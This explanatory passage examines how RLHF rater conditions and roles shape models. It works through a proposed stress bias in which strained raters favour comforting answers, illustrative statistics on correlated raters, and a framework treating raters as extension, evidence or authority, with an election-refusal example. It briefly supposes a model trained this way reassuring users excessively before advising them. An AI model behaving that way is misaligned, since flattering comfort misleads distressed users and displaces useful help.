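The same rater might also judge differently when stressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose to test this. They suspect that raters who work for long periods with distressing material come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. If so, a model trained on their choices might reassure distressed users at length before giving them any advice.

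Their calculation shows how such an effect could spread from the raters to the model. Suppose raters make 20% of their judgements under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. If they would otherwise have chosen each answer half the time, they now choose the comforting one 53% of the time. This raises its reward by 0.12 relative to the other answer's, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the ideal model gives the comforting answer 77% of the time.

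More ratings would not correct this if the strain is just as common among the additional raters. Checks on agreement might not reveal it either, because people who share a workplace and a schedule could shift together. Shared conditions also make a large group less informative than it looks. For $n$ raters in a group whose judgements have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard correction divides the number of raters by

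$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much independent information as 48.

These numbers are all illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured an effect, and they say its size in real systems is unknown. Most of the evidence that such work is stressful comes from content moderators, who view violent or abusive material to filter it out, rather than from raters who compare a chatbot's answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do list predictions that would count against their proposal if they failed. For instance, raters' choices should drift over a working session, especially after many sensitive prompts, and this drift should remain after accounting for changes in topic and instructions.

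Outsiders can test only some of these predictions, because developers hold the records of who rated what and when. Even if a model is unusually comforting, its developer might have wanted it that way. An effect on factual accuracy would be easier to interpret. Tired raters presumably check fewer claims, and an audit could test this by comparing how many planted errors raters catch at the start and end of a shift.

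### In what capacity do raters judge?

Whether a rater's influence on a model is a fault depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Under evidence, they help the designers learn a fact or what a community thinks. Under authority, they have a right to decide how the model should behave, because they represent the people it affects.

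One of Coyne's examples is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Suppose answer A says that Joe Biden won, answer B declines to take a position, and 60% of raters prefer A. Each role gives the same split a different meaning:

| Raters' role | Whom to ask | What the 60–40 split means | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Some raters misunderstood what the designers want | The designers decide, and may overrule the 60% |
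| Evidence about the fact | People who know the election result | Some raters may lack knowledge | Establish who won |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample of the public | About 60% of the public prefers A | Designers weigh both views |
| Authority | A representative group with the right to decide | A has won a vote | The majority's choice binds the designers |

If raters' judgements are evidence about a fact, a model can reasonably give the majority's answer nearly every time. When each rater has an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority of 11 raters is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Relying on the majority works this well only if the raters' mistakes are independent. Raters who all trust a confident tone will make the same mistake, and adding more of these raters won't help.

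If the aim is to learn what the public thinks, a model that gives answer A 98% of the time badly misrepresents a 60–40 split. For this purpose, Coyne recommends keeping the proportions in the data instead of reducing them to a majority vote, and not judging raters by how often they agree, since low agreement would be part of the finding.

Coyne treats the election question as a matter of authority. The question has a factual answer, but Coyne argues that whether a model should refuse to give it is a question of democratic legitimacy. This separates what the answer is from whether the model should give it, which a single comparison mixes together. A representative group might have the right to decide whether a model should stay silent about an election, but a vote for silence wouldn't change who won or remove the result from the model's weights.

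Raters have this kind of authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers agree to be bound by their choices. Neither InstructGPT's contractors nor Anthropic's crowdworkers met those conditions. Coyne classes InstructGPT mainly as extension, because OpenAI chose raters who agreed with its researchers, and Anthropic's early assistant as evidence, because its crowdworkers could interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. A developer that chooses raters who agree with it and then presents their judgements as the public's view would be shifting responsibility for its own decisions onto the raters.

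Raters may not know whether to apply the company's standards, their own or the public's. OpenAI's instructions asked them to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves this open. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters agree so little. Two people could have the same opinion of an answer and still choose differently because one is guessing what OpenAI wants.

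Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate judgements for separate qualities. Designers could set the tone themselves, doctors could check a medication dose, and a representative group could decide when a model should refuse to discuss politics. The developer would still have to decide how to weigh these judgements when they conflict. In ordinary preference training, raters already weigh one quality against another whenever they pick an answer. Coyne adds that the three roles also apply to the weighting, so developers would have to say whether they should set it themselves.
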